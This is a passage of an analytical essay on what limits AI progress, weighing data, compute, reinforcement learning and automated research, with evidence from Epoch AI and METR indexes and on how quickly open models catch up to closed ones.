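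So capability improved faster while OpenAI's pretraining did not advance. Epoch AI finds, on its own version of the index, that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Sutskever's near-term forecast that models would improve by computing for longer was therefore good, but his claim about the end of pretraining looks wrong so far, or at least early.

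Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures and found it on three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks set up like this, which may explain the result. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it is hard to attribute the faster progress to any one of them.

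The dates support reinforcement learning as the main cause. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The simplest explanation is that both companies started large-scale training on reasoning, about a year apart. That would also explain Anthropic's speed-up without AI agents doing the company's research, which many people had assumed was the cause.

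In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that gets better at working through a problem over thousands of tokens can gain on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way up to 2025 and mainly in prediction since then, so that the indexes rose steadily throughout. This is a hypothesis, and the note had less review than METR's usual reports. If it is right, a shortage of text could slow the fall in loss for years before it affected what models can do.

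### Four views of the limit

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel holds that data has driven most of the recent progress. He sees little sign that models have become better at learning from few examples, and thinks developers have mostly trained them on a wider and better range of examples. He counts reinforcement learning as one way of doing this, since the model learns to predict its own successful attempts much as it predicts web text. The uneven gains, with no acceleration on WeirdML V2, are what one would expect if he is right. Patel would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will complement their work.

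This view defines data too broadly. If every successful attempt counts as data, then so does much of what other people would call compute or training method, and the claim that data drives progress becomes hard to refute. The broad definition also makes the data limit look less firm, since a developer who wants more attempts can buy more chips.

A second group of researchers draws that conclusion and holds that compute can be turned into data. If a model makes 64 attempts at each task and each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, as Mechanize assumes, 100,000 practice tasks yield 3.2 trillion tokens in a single training run, more than K2-Horizon's whole mid-training corpus. Most of those tokens come from failed attempts or near repeats. Still, the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss is strong evidence that the conversion works. But it depends on good graders, so a given amount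 of compute produces a great deal of data about programming and very little about negotiating with a customer.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with human text becoming a minor source. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaGo Zero, an older precedent, learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

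Pachocki's remark about groundbreaking mathematics gives Silver and Sutton some support, because a new proof cannot be copied from the corpus. But the model that found it had first learned to predict a vast amount of human text. Proofs can also be checked by software immediately, whereas a farm trial takes a season, and an agent cannot be allowed to repeat a bad decision about a patient thousands of times. Experience seems likely to replace human text first in fields where practice tasks are already easy to build.

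The fourth view is that automated researchers will solve the problem by finding better data or a more efficient way to learn. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that choosing data is well suited to automation, because an agent can train models on many candidate corpora and see which does best. People learn from far less language than models do, so there is certainly room to improve how models learn.

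Some improvements work only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. Some past progress in methods would then have depended on growth in compute, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not count on repeating it. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in between. The same problem applies to data, because a filter that is best for a small model is too strict for a large one. Small experiments can therefore mislead automated researchers just as they mislead people.

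Patel leaves open whether researchers that learn inefficiently can find a better way to learn. Much of the disagreement between the four views is about transfer, or whether practice on graded tasks makes a model better at ungraded ones. If it does, the supply of graders matters less every year, and the second and third views are mostly right. Otherwise, developers will have to collect examples for each trade separately, as Patel expects. Experiments so far support neither extreme.

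### What fast catch-up shows

Patel also argues that data must be driving progress because followers catch up so quickly. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. At 14 points a year, that is less than 5 points on the index, about the gap between o1 and o3. A follower can collect a leader's answers through its public interface, he says, but cannot see its settings, training tricks or small changes of architecture. If those were driving progress, catching up should be harder than it is.

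A follower can copy answers from other companies' models for post-training, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this. For pretraining, a follower still has to gather its own web text, and the 2026 reports on open models show developers doing so extensively.

The claim that methods are hard to copy is much weaker. DeepSeek and other developers publish detailed descriptions of their training, researchers change employers, and knowing that a method works saves followers many failed experiments. The best test case is probably OpenAI's o1. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from customers, so its most valuable data was difficult to copy. In January 2025, four months after o1's first preview, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, and described the reinforcement learning behind it. One version had learned to reason without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek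 may have benefited from OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI alleged, but the method had clearly spread too.

A fairer test would compare the lag across skills. If copied answers explain the fast catch-up, open models should be closest behind in coding and mathematics, where a leading model's answers contain most of what a follower needs. They should be further behind on rare facts and specialist fields, where extracting the leading model's knowledge would take millions of questions. A single average of four months cannot show whether the lag varies in this way. That average could also understate the lag, since followers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

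Copying probably shortens the lag, most of all in post-training. But it reveals little about what limits the leading laboratory, which has to find or make the data that the others copy.
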